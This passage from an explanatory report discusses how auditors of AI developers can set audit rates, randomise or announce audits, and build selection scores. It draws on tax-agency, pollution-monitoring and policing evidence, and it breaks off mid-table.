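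A rate that is too high does little harm by comparison. At 0.6, the auditor loses 0.6 and still deters the developer even if audits catch only 34 per cent of violations. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) takes a similarly cautious approach to auditing many agents at once, choosing audit probabilities by how well the auditor does in the worst equilibrium rather than counting on agents to respond in the way that suits it. In the invented case, however, even an audit that is sure to happen doesn't deter the developer if audits catch fewer than 20 per cent of violations, so the auditor needs to improve its tests before raising the rate.

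Audits also miss faults because they examine only some of a company's controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls and has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a deficiency in any control it inspects. The auditor then has a 32 per cent chance of finding a given deficiency in one audit, and a 69 per cent chance over three annual audits if nobody fixes it in the meantime. The book concludes that auditors should improve their detection or target their inspections better rather than simply add staff. But under the book's formula, perfect detection would raise the chance in one audit only to 40 per cent, the same as inspecting two more controls. Better detection is therefore preferable only if it costs less, as it may when software can do the checking.

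False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. Suppose an audit wrongly accuses a compliant developer one time in ten, and the developer loses 10 when this happens. The audit rate needed for deterrence then rises from 0.4 to 0.44.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) models an inspector that can raise false alarms. The inspector announces which observations will raise an alarm, as several international safeguards systems do, and the inspectee then decides whether to comply. If the inspector raises the alarm on weaker evidence, it can catch more violations but will also accuse more innocent parties. With the numbers above, this strengthens deterrence only if each extra percentage point of detection brings fewer than two extra points of false alarms. An auditor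 also has to consider the harm false accusations do to everyone else.

### Announcing where the audit will look

Even at a single audit rate, an audit can be much more likely to catch some violations than others. If an audit catches half of one kind of violation and a tenth of another, with the same gains and penalties as before, a developer who is sure to be audited will avoid the first kind and commit the second.

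*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that shifts its effort in response to an announced audit plan. The auditor works with statistics on several categories of harm, such as how often a screening system wrongly flags members of each group. The statistics include random noise to protect the people in the data, a method called differential privacy. A limited "privacy budget" determines the total noise required, so more precision on one category means less on another. The auditor also has limited staff to follow up on the results. It announces how it will divide the privacy budget and staff among the categories, and the developer then decides where to reduce harm. Since the developer wants to limit both its costs and its exposure to the audit, it does the least to reduce harm in the categories the auditor will examine least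 closely.

In one example, three categories each start with a harm of 1, but society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others. If the auditor divides its follow-up and privacy budget equally, the developer reduces the harm in each category to 0.838. If the auditor instead puts 60 per cent of its follow-up and 80 per cent of its privacy budget into the first category, harm falls to 0.687 there and to 0.952 in each of the other two.

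The result is judged by an "observability gap", which weights harm more heavily the more it matters to society and the less well the auditor observes it. The gap falls by 17 per cent. Harm weighted only by its importance to society falls by about 5 per cent, and total unweighted harm rises from 2.51 to 2.59. The second allocation is therefore better only if the auditor is right about which harms matter most.

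Burnat and Davidson also tested a procedure that searches for a good allocation by predicting the developer's response. In simulations, for all but the tightest privacy budget, it reduced the gap by 5 to 14 per cent compared with an equal division when all harms mattered equally, and by 20 to 44 per cent when they did not. In the second case, it also did 13 to 20 per cent better than dividing resources in proportion to each harm's importance. The simulated developers respond perfectly to the announcement, and Burnat and Davidson say that nobody has yet tested whether real developers do. The model also assumes that the auditor will announce the allocation, so it can help an auditor decide which allocation to announce, but it doesn't compare announcing an allocation with keeping it secret.

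### Announcing how many tests to run

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison, for audits of "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular people's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Privacy law may require a company to delete someone's data, but thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly.

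In the model, the company chooses a number ε, which is smaller the more thoroughly it unlearns, and the auditor chooses m, the number of tests. Each test misses the remaining data with a probability of about e^(−ε). If the company fails even one test, it is fined and ordered to unlearn properly. The probability of detection is therefore about 1 − e^(−mε). With ε at 0.5, the auditor would catch the company 78 per cent of the time with three tests and 95 per cent with six.

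The auditor cares about its surplus (income from fines minus the cost of tests) and how thoroughly the company unlearns. If it keeps the number of tests secret, that number cannot influence the company's decision, so the auditor chooses the number only to maximise its surplus. If it announces the number first, it can take the company's response into account.

Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor always does better by announcing, but announcing doesn't always improve compliance. If the auditor gives enough weight to its surplus, it uses the announcement to commit to fewer tests, and the company unlearns less thoroughly than it would have under secrecy. This benefits the auditor but harms the people who asked for their data to be deleted. In the invented case above, the announcement leads to more compliance because the auditor counts harm in full and treats fines as worth nothing to itself.

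The model's numbers come from an experiment that measured how much accuracy a small classifier of handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 training examples, lost through unlearning. With equal weights on surplus and compliance, announcing the number of tests raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563 per cent over secrecy, and the company's by up to 41 per cent. The larger figure for the auditor in the paper's abstract, 2,549 per cent, compares announced audits with a simpler method that ignores how the company will respond. Percentages like these can be very large when the original payoff is close to zero, so they are poor evidence of how much a real regulator would gain.

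The model also assumes that the tests make independent errors. If the tests tend to miss the same problems, running six may detect little more than running three, and a company may be less likely to be caught than the formula implies. An auditor should therefore find out how often its tests fail together before it publishes how many it will run.

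## Drawing audits at random and keeping the draw private

An auditor can announce that it will check a third of all reports without telling anyone which ones. A developer that falsifies any report then runs some risk of being caught.

### What to draw, and with what chances

An auditor can draw the model, the date or the topic at random. Drawing the model makes sense when the auditor cannot examine every model. A random date is useful even if every model gets an audit, because developers keep changing models and their safeguards after release. If the topic is random, a developer that knows an audit is coming still has to prepare for questions about cyberattacks, biological weapons and the security of its own computers.

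The chances need not be equal. In the Las Vegas area, every food business gets an unannounced inspection at least once a year, according to Southern Nevada Health District's *Restaurant Inspection Search*. Beyond that, the frequency depends on the business's past compliance and on a risk category from 1 to 4, as Southern Nevada Health District's *Food establishment operations* explains. An AI auditor could do something similar by giving every model a minimum chance, m, and dividing the remaining audits according to risk. With B audits and N models, the chance for a model with risk score r is

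p = m + (B − N × m) × r / R

where R is the sum of all the risk scores. Suppose there are four audits for twenty models, of which five have a risk score of 3 and fifteen a score of 1. With a minimum of 0.1, each high-risk model has a 0.3 chance of an audit and each of the others about 0.17.

Without a minimum chance of being audited, a developer whose model counts as low-risk could ignore the auditor, and the auditor would never find out whether it had misjudged that model's risk. But a small chance may not deter anyone. If the chance is 0.17, the threat of an audit deters a developer only if getting caught would lose it more than five times what it would gain from a violation, even if audits catch every violation.

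### Twelve reports, four audits

Suppose a developer reports every month how often its model complies with dangerous requests, and the auditor checks four of the year's twelve reports against the underlying data. If the developer knows which four, it can safely misreport in the other eight months.

If the auditor picks four of twelve reports at random and keeps the draw private, a single false report has a two-thirds chance of escaping. The developer's chance of escaping falls with each additional false report. If six are false, only 15 of the 495 possible draws miss all of them, so the developer escapes 3 per cent of the time.

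| False reports | Chance of escape if the dates are known | If the draw is private and audits catch every false report they check | If the draw is private and audits catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A private draw is much better at catching habitual misreporting than at catching a single lie. A developer with one bad month to hide will usually get away with it, so the auditor has to rely on the penalty to deter the lie. Even if the auditor detects every false report it checks, the penalty must be more than twice what the developer gains by lying.

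A fixed number of audits can also run out early, as in von Stengel's game. If the auditor checks reports as they arrive, the developer has an average of 1.6 safe months left after the fourth audit. Drawing one month from each quarter is worse, because the developer is safe for the rest of the quarter after each audit, an average of four months a year.

One solution is to wait until all twelve reports are in before making the draw, provided the developer has to keep the data. This delays the discovery of any problem by up to a year. Alternatively, the auditor can make a separate draw every month, with a one-in-three chance of an audit. Any month could then be audited, but six false reports would all escape audit 9 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent. The auditor would also have to do seven or more audits in about one year in fifteen.

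### A simulated company that knows the schedule

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a similar situation. A company reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds, which represent six years of the half-yearly reports that EU law requires from very large online platforms. The auditor chooses its audit policy, then the company chooses how it will report, and neither can change its plan during the run. In an audited round, the auditor sees the true figure and flags the report if the gap is too large to explain by chance.

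In one test, the auditor draws four rounds at random and tells the company which they are. The company reports honestly in those four and overstates its figure by 0.05 in the other eight. The auditor never catches the overstatement in 30 runs.

Burnat and Davidson then keep the draw private and test two other ways of cheating. One company overstates its figure every time. The other guesses which four rounds the auditor will check and reports honestly only in those. The auditor catches each company in all 30 of its runs. The second result is not surprising, since that company could escape only by guessing all four rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance. Neither company overstates its figure just once or twice, which is the kind of cheating a private draw is least likely to catch.

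They also test a policy that starts with two scheduled audits and, if either finds a gap of more than 0.04, audits every round after that. Against a company that always overstates, this policy halves the total misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with four evenly spaced audits. But a company that knows the two dates reports honestly on both, never triggers the extra audits, and misreports in the other ten rounds.

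### Hiding behind thin evidence

A company can also escape by basing its report on fewer people, and a private draw does nothing to stop this. The simulated auditor flags a reported figure x, based on n people, if it differs from the truth by more than

1.96 × √(x(1 − x) / n)

When x is 0.5, this margin is 0.031 for a report on 1,000 people and 0.098 for a report on 100. An overstatement of 0.05 therefore exceeds the margin in the larger sample but could be due to chance in the smaller one. By reporting on only 100 people, the company could keep overstating by 0.05 even if the auditor checked every round. An AI developer could similarly report on 100 of its model's conversations instead of 1,000, choosing ones that make the model look safer.

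In the simulation, the auditor catches the company at the first audit if it also flags any report based on fewer than 500 people. But this rule also flags honest companies with few users, so an auditor would need some way to tell them from dishonest ones.

Something like this seems to happen with air pollution monitors in the United States. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied a Jersey City monitor suspected of having been shut down deliberately during a traffic jam in 2013. It took 33 per cent fewer samples on days when the authorities had issued pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

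Burnat and Davidson's results show which kinds of cheating an audit policy can miss, but not how common they are. They chose numbers that would make the loopholes appear, and assumed that the auditor knows the true figure exactly. The simulation also has no penalties, so a company that always overstates keeps doing so after the auditor catches it. Keeping the draw private therefore helps the auditor detect overstatement in the simulation but doesn't make the company's reports more accurate.

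### What people do when they can predict inspections

Polluters take advantage of a published schedule. The EPA lets many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that pollution around 1,193 of these sites was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual legal limit, and there was no gap near sites that measured every day.

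The EPA uses the measurements to judge whole counties, and counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and may lose highway funding. Local governments therefore have a motive to keep the readings low. Zou found that on days when the monitors were running, they were 10 per cent more likely to issue warnings asking residents to cut pollution.

Two field experiments compared predictable and unpredictable enforcement, whereas Zou did not observe a random schedule. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019) report on a campaign against drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Its main phase covered 183 police stations. Some always put their checkpoint at the spot the local police chief considered best for catching drunk drivers, others chose each night at random from the three best spots, and a third group ran no campaign.

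Random checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 29 per cent and deaths by 30 per cent, while fixed ones had no significant effect on either. The difference between the two was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Although the fixed checkpoints were in the best places, the police caught slightly fewer drunk drivers per night there after the first two weeks, which suggests that drivers had learned to take another road. Daytime accidents rose by nearly 10 per cent where the checkpoints moved around, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in such experiments. Some drivers there may have started drinking earlier.

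The second experiment took place in Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomly assigned 106 groups of street markets to different kinds of enforcement and sent people posing as shoppers to ask for hake. Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling it by 19.2 percentage points compared with markets without inspections. Inspections on a regular schedule reduced it by 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two reductions was significant (p = 0.036).

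Vendors also learned how the inspectors worked. Some hid the fish in a cooler at the back, while others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Frequent inspections reduced sales by 7 points and less frequent ones by 16.2. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors who saw more inspections found the loopholes sooner. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), so this result is a weak argument for auditing less often. But if an AI auditor uses the same methods every time, those it audits could also learn to evade them, even if the audit dates are random.

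Even very short notice can change what an inspector finds. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) analysed 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants in Las Vegas casinos, hotels and shopping malls, where an inspector often visits several restaurants in a row. The first has almost no warning, but the others may hear that the inspector is in the building. The same restaurant received 21 per cent more penalty points when it was inspected first than when it was inspected later, and 31 per cent more citations for critical violations, those most directly linked to food poisoning. The effect was strongest for violations that staff could fix quickly.

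An AI developer can switch on a filter or restrict access to a model's files within an hour, though it can't retrain a large model that quickly. An auditor who plans to examine several of a developer's models should therefore start on all of them at once. Makofske suggests that health departments could send teams of inspectors for the same reason.

### Whether to hide the audit rate too

Laboratory experiments on tax reporting support keeping the draw private. Alm and McKee, in *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, had students earn money and decide how much of it to report to a tax agency. They told some students that they would definitely be audited and others that they would not. Students who were told to expect an audit reported more of their income, the others reported less, and overall compliance fell. Telling students that audits would uncover more of their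 hidden income made a difference only if they expected an audit.

Keeping the audit rate secret as well has a less clear benefit. A developer that cares only about its average payoff will behave the same whether it knows the rate is 0.3 or is unsure of the rate but expects it to average 0.3. Secrecy helps only if uncertainty makes the developer more cautious or leads it to overestimate the rate.

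Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2016) tested an unknown audit rate on 200 students, 200 employees whose tax a third party normally handles, and 120 self-employed people who file their own returns. The students complied least but reacted most strongly to changes in the rules, particularly to not knowing the rate. Experiments on students may therefore exaggerate how much uncertainty affects experienced taxpayers, and even more so how much it affects companies with legal departments.

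Uncertainty has not always increased compliance. In another laboratory tax game, telling people exactly how the audit probability varied with circumstances did not reduce compliance compared with telling them only the average, and in one version of the game compliance was higher when they were told.

People may also misunderstand random selection. *Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper, 2022) finds that when audits don't depend on what people report, people who have been audited think another audit is less likely. Researchers call this the "bomb-crater effect", after the belief that a second bomb will not land in the same place. But when people could reduce their risk of an audit by reporting more income, they learned to do so and complied more after an audit. An auditor that makes a new random draw each month should therefore tell developers that an audit in March does not make one in April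 less likely.

An auditor that keeps its audit rate secret also gives up the advantage of a binding announcement, and it is harder to catch if it quietly cuts its audits. Publishing the rate and keeping only the draw private seems better, unless the rate is too low to deter anyone.

### Telling people where enforcement will fall

An auditor with too few audits to deter everyone can name a limited pool of developers, much as Lazear's inspector names a pool of checks. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) imagine 100 people, of whom 50 always obey the law and 50 break it unless they are sure the police will catch them. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random from all 100, each person has a 0.5 chance of being checked, and all 50 potential offenders commit crimes.

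Now suppose that half the citizens have brown eyes, that eye colour is unrelated to crime, and that the police announce they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. The 25 potential offenders with brown eyes obey the law, and the number of crimes falls from 50 to 25. The announcement is essential because people who don't know they face a higher risk have no reason to change their behaviour.

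Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups, one checked more heavily than the other, however gains from crime vary across the population. Two groups are better than one when a moderate risk of being caught deters few people and a high risk deters many. If a moderate risk already deters most people, the police should spread their checks evenly.

Suppose the auditor with four audits for twenty models must give a developer at least a 0.4 chance of an audit to deter a violation, and that each developer has one model. The weighted draw above, with chances of 0.3 and 0.17, would deter nobody. If the auditor instead picks nine models at random, announces them, and privately draws its four audits from those nine, each has a 0.44 chance of an audit and all nine developers comply. The other eleven are free to violate. The auditor could reserve one audit to give those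 eleven a minimum chance, but the remaining three audits could deter only seven developers, so it would give up some compliance to learn what the rest are doing.

Crackdowns work only if offenders can't move out of the targeted group. People can't escape a crackdown based on eye colour, but a drunk driver can avoid one on a particular road by taking another. If an AI auditor announces a crackdown on models released before July, a developer can wait until July to release its model. If the crackdown covers one topic, the developer can neglect the others. A lottery among models already on the market is harder to avoid.

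Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders announce some of their speed checks, choosing the roads and times at least a month ahead. Eeckhout and colleagues used data on 6.5 million cars to compare speeding during announced and unannounced checks. They estimated that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement would be close to its cost.

Duflo and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if the Rajasthan police had announced the start of their campaign. Given drivers' actual beliefs, the announcement would have helped moderately. If drivers had been familiar enough with such campaigns to know what to expect, it would have stopped drunk driving entirely, during the campaign and afterwards. An AI auditor should therefore expect its announcements to work better once developers have seen it carry out a few campaigns.

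### What surprise costs, and how to manage it with few developers

Unpredictable inspections are harder to plan. Inspectors in Chile had to be on call for longer, and Zou doubts that random dates would suit pollution monitors whose filters need careful fieldwork and laboratory analysis. Drawing the dates a year ahead would make planning easier, but Zou points out that local governments might pass them on to polluters. An AI auditor has the same problem if it needs to book outside experts months in advance, but it could book them for a period without telling them which developer or topic they will work on.

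Surprise audits also burden honest developers. They have to keep engineers and lawyers available at short notice, and an audit in the week of a release could delay it. An auditor can reduce this burden by arranging user accounts, confidentiality agreements and contacts in advance, so that only the date and topic come as a surprise. It can also promise to limit how long each audit lasts, but capping the number of audits per year could again leave the developer with months when it knows it won't be audited.

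Tests that need only ordinary access to a public model burden the developer very little and require no notice. It makes sense to use these for most surprise checks and to save unannounced visits for things a developer could quickly hide or fix, such as who can copy the model's files.

Audits are harder to keep unpredictable when there are only a few frontier developers. If there are five and the auditor examines two a year, the other three know they are safe for the rest of the year once they hear about the second audit. Giving each developer an independent 0.4 chance of being audited each year avoids this, but the auditor would then do no audits in 8 per cent of years and three or more in almost a third.

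With so few companies, an auditor may do better to examine all of them and randomise which topics it checks. Five developers, twelve months and ten topics make 600 combinations. If each combination has a 0.1 chance of being selected, a developer can expect about one check a month but won't know on which topic. A violation that lasts a month has a 0.1 chance of coinciding with a check on its topic, while one that lasts all year has a 0.72 chance of coinciding with at least one.

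## Scoring who gets audited with a secret formula, as tax agencies do

Random selection keeps every developer at risk of an audit, but it often picks models with nothing wrong. An auditor that knows something about each candidate can instead compute a selection score, which ranks candidates by how likely an audit is to find a fault, and audit the highest-ranked first. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has chosen tax returns this way since 1971 and keeps the formula secret.

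Well-aimed inspections can achieve much more than random ones. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India that doubled its inspections of some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly better than the others, and inspectors found few extreme polluters on the random visits. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Using a model fitted to these data, the researchers estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

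The police experiment in Rajasthan had the opposite result, with random checkpoints working better than checkpoints fixed at the best locations. But drivers could avoid a checkpoint by taking another road, whereas a factory can't easily stop looking like a polluter. Whether a score helps an AI auditor therefore depends partly on how easily developers can change the facts that go into it.

### From random audits to a ranking

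The IRS calls its formula the Discriminant Function, or DIF. Before the IRS had the formula, experienced examiners went through returns by hand. They could not read every return, and their standards varied. In *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, Hiniker, who worked at the agency, explains how it built the formula.

The IRS starts by auditing a random sample of returns in depth, because ordinary audits only show what is wrong with returns that somebody already suspected. It then sorts the audited returns into classes, mainly by income and by whether the taxpayer has a business or a farm, and builds a separate scoring formula for each class.

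Within a class, analysts compare returns whose tax changed a lot after an audit with returns whose tax changed little or not at all, and leave out those in between. At first they also left out returns whose tax went down, because these had no distinctive pattern. Administrators later found this politically unacceptable, so the IRS now counts large changes in either direction. Hiniker expects this to make the formula slightly less efficient.

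For each line of the tax return, the analysts divide the possible amounts into about ten zones. They then calculate a likelihood ratio for each zone, which is the share of high-change returns that fall in it divided by the share of low-change returns that do. These are some of the zones in Hiniker's hypothetical example:

| Amount reported | High-change returns | Low-change returns | Likelihood ratio | Points, if the line has a weight of 2 |
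|---|---|---|---|---|
| $101–200 | 25% | 15% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $201–225 | 20% | 8% | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| $226–250 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $301–375 | 10% | 21% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| $451 or more | 1% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The score for a return is

S = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₙrₙ

where r is the likelihood ratio for the amount on each line and λ is the weight of that line. The weights come from discriminant analysis, a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher developed in the 1930s, and they allow for the fact that some lines tend to rise and fall together. The analysts dropped the least useful lines one at a time until losing another would have made the formula noticeably worse. This usually left 10 to 15.

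Most returns are roughly correct, so they dominate the calculation, but the IRS only cares about ranking the worst ones. The analysts therefore discarded roughly the lower-scoring half and fitted a new formula to the rest, which improved the ranking at the top by 10 to 15 per cent.

The IRS tested the formula against two simpler sets of rules and human reviewers, using each to select from the same 13,000 returns. It audited every return that any method picked, and the formula was the best at finding large changes in tax.

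A computer now scores every return as it arrives, and staff start with the highest scores in each class. Experienced examiners then decide whether to audit a return and which issues to look at, since the score measures only the overall potential for a change in tax. TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a report by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, shows that many high-scoring returns are still not audited. In the 2016 fiscal year, the IRS closed 30 per cent of the DIF returns in its field inventory without examining them, mostly because it had more than its staff could handle. It did not record the scores of these returns, so it could not tell whether its screeners were dropping the right ones.

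### The law that keeps the formula secret

Hiniker could publish the method because it is of little use to a tax evader without the real zones and weights. A taxpayer who knew them could easily game the score. In his example, reporting $230 instead of $220 would lower the taxpayer's score by three points.

The IRS also wanted to keep the results of the random audits secret, because anyone who had them could recalculate the zones and weights. Philip and Susan Long requested the results under the Freedom of Information Act. The IRS had given the Longs all of its statistical tables before the first appeal ruling, according to a Department of Justice brief, and the dispute was over the source material, such as computer tapes and the examiners' check sheets. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act covered the tapes, and that the tax code did not exempt them as long as releasing them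 posed no significant risk of identifying taxpayers.

Congress changed the law in 1981. Section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code, in the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* (2021), now provides that no law requires the IRS to disclose "standards used or to be used for the selection of returns for examination" or the data behind those standards. A Department of Justice newsletter explained at the time that the amendment reversed the decisions in the Long cases.

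The protection applies only if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure "will seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement" of the tax laws. A legislature could let an AI auditor keep its selection rule secret under a similar condition, so that the auditor would have to give a reason for withholding each part.

The IRS also keeps the scores of individual returns secret. In 2019 a lawyer in its Chief Counsel's office advised a colleague on what the agency had to hand over in a lawsuit. In the reply, published by the IRS (2019), the lawyer said that a DIF score counts as a selection standard and "we would withhold" it.

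The agency keeps its formula secret mainly because taxpayers would use the information to avoid audits. It showed Elzayn, Smith and colleagues its selection processes for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), but its policy prevented them from disclosing anything that would let taxpayers "manipulate their risk of selection". This is a strong argument for secrecy when the score is built from the taxpayer's own entries, which are easy to change. It is much weaker when the score uses facts that the taxpayer doesn't control.

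### What tax agencies tell the public

The IRS publishes a lot about its programme for checking tax returns against other records. Employers, banks and others report what they have paid people, and the agency's computers look for differences between these reports and the returns. *Document Matching, Analysis & Case Selection* (2025), a chapter of the IRS staff manual, names many of the forms compared and lists the factors that staff weigh when selecting cases, including the revenue at stake, the burden on taxpayers and whether someone has made the same error before. The IRS has blacked out some of the detailed rules in the published version.

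Telling people about this check probably encourages honesty, because an employee can't alter the employer's copy. The IRS estimates that people misreport 55 per cent of their income when no tax is withheld and others report little or none of it, according to TIGTA's *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020).

CFO's *‘New and Improved’ Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program?* explains that the agency also publishes the guides its examiners use for particular industries, hoping to increase voluntary compliance. The government has disclosed a few inputs to audit selection, such as records of births and child custody, and has said that race and place of residence play no part.

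The Australian Taxation Office is more open about what draws its attention. It publishes lists of warning signs for private companies and wealthy families, including large one-off transactions, a lifestyle that declared income could not support, and results out of line with similar businesses. It also publishes benchmarks for small businesses. A café owner can look up what share of turnover cafés of a similar size usually spend, and the office warns that a business outside the range may attract a closer look.

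The benchmark helps honest owners catch bookkeeping errors before the tax office does, but it also lets dishonest ones work out how much income they can hide while staying within the range. The warning signs are harder to exploit because the lists don't specify how much each sign counts. Comparing tax evasion in the two countries would not show which policy works better, since their tax systems differ in many other ways.

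### How well the secret formula works

If the DIF ranked returns perfectly, audits of the highest-scoring returns would find the most unpaid tax. In its 2019 report, TIGTA sorted 3,430 audited returns from 11 classes into four score ranges. In seven of the classes, the top range did not have the highest average tax assessment. The IRS objected that the period was too short, the ranges were badly drawn and the sample left out some examiners' work. TIGTA then repeated the analysis with about 41,000 returns and 20 ranges. This time, the top range did not have the highest average assessment in nine of the 11 classes, or in seven after an adjustment for extreme values.

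This is a harsh test, because a useful score can still put the best returns in the second or third range from the top. In the three largest classes, the average assessment in the top range was between 1.7 and 2.8 times the average in the bottom one. In the class with the biggest difference, the average rose from $3,921 in the bottom range to $11,151 in the top. In some other classes the score hardly seemed to matter, and in three the bottom range did better than the top.

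The IRS also pointed out that nearly all the audited returns came from the top 2 or 3 per cent of scores. A formula can be good at separating these returns from the rest even if it is bad at ranking them against each other. TIGTA replied that the ranking within this group mattered because the IRS chose its audits from it. The IRS added that it had already updated 10 of the 11 formulas, and it rejected a recommendation to use the results of ordinary audits to improve them.

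Audits chosen by the DIF formula from 2014 to 2018 led to an average assessment of $15,185, compared with $5,952 for audits in the random research programme, according to TIGTA's 2020 report. This comparison is rough because the research programme samples some types of taxpayer more heavily than others. The formula's advantage over a simple lottery could be larger or smaller than this gap.

The same report suggests that a simple rule can do better than the formula. The inspector general looked at returns that reported no receipts from a business but claimed at least $100,000 in losses. The IRS had audited 1,142 such returns, assessing an average of $53,183, and had never selected another 33,176. The average for the unselected returns might well be lower, since examiners may have had other reasons to pick the 1,142.

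Three local projects that targeted similar returns brought in 11, 49 and 55 per cent more per hour of work than DIF audits. In two of them, the average assessment per return was slightly lower than for DIF audits, and the gain came from quicker audits. The published report blacks out the criteria these projects used, but it openly recommends a national project on returns with no receipts and losses above $100,000. A taxpayer could avoid that rule by inventing a few dollars of receipts. The IRS declined to carry out the project.

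When TIGTA did its fieldwork in 2019, the IRS had not compared the DIF with other methods for about 13 years. Only a few IRS employees had access to the details of how the agency developed the formula. Secrecy may have made this neglect easier, because outside statisticians could not show that they had a better method.

Money per audit is also an incomplete measure of a formula's value. Older IRS research, cited in the 2020 report, estimated that the deterrent effect of audits was more than 11 times as large as the adjustments they directly produced. The audits that find the most underpaid tax may not be the most effective at deterring underpayment, as in Lazear's example of the auditor that looks idle.

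### The racial disparity in audits

When a selection rule is secret, outsiders may be unable to tell whom it burdens. Elzayn and colleagues studied 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits of them. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though it doesn't collect data on race.

The researchers did not know taxpayers' race either, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others in two ways. Weighting each return by that probability gave audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Fitting a straight line to audit rates against the probability gave a gap of 1.34 points. They checked both methods on about 2.5 million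 taxpayers in North Carolina whose race appeared in voter records. The weighted estimate was too low and the straight-line estimate too high, so the true gap should lie between them.

About 70 per cent of the gap came from differences among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants who had underreported their taxes by similar amounts. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit.

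| How the auditor chooses among EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual underreporting, if the auditor knew it | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The disparity depended largely on what the IRS chose to look for. Audits of Black claimants more often found a claim for a child who did not qualify, which leads to a large overclaim of credits. The people who underreported the most tax were mainly business owners hiding income and were disproportionately not Black. Looking for overclaimed credits was also much cheaper, since audits of claimants with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 each on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants.

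The main cause was the Dependent Database, a system separate from the DIF that selects returns automatically without human review. It accounted for 78.5 per cent of the gap among EITC claimants. The government had already disclosed that this system looked for people who did not qualify for credits, but its effect on Black taxpayers was unknown. Publishing the formula alone would not have revealed that effect, because the researchers also needed the returns, the audit results and a way to estimate race. They had confidential access to all of this, and the Treasury Department checked the paper for protected information before they released it.

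In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face higher audit rates, and repeated that it did not consider race. In September the IRS (2023) wrote that its own work had validated the general findings. It promised to substantially reduce postal audits focused on certain credits, and it had already changed how its risk score used information about where children live. The agency said tests suggested this change would reduce the disparity and find more errors. It also began trials of two other selection methods and promised to publish the results.

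An AI auditor could create a similar imbalance without intending to. Missing paperwork is easy to detect and probably more common at small companies. If the formula weights it heavily, the auditor may spend most of its time on small developers while a large one with perfect paperwork releases a more dangerous model. The auditor should therefore publish what share of its audits goes to each type of developer, even if it keeps the formula secret.

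### A selection score for AI models

Suppose an AI auditor gives each model points, audits the models with the highest totals, and gives every other model a small chance of a random audit.

| Input | Points | Cheapest way to avoid the points | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training used more than 10^26 computing operations | 2 | Train a smaller model | Everything |
| Required safety documents are missing | 1 each, up to 3 | Write the documents | Everything |
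| Outsiders found a serious incident that the developer had not reported | 3 each, up to 6 | Report incidents | Everything |
| A safety test score rose by more than 10 points between releases, with no explanation | 2 | Split the rise between two releases | The input, but not the 10-point threshold |
| The developer changed the model in the two weeks before a scheduled test | 1 | Make the change a week earlier | Nothing |

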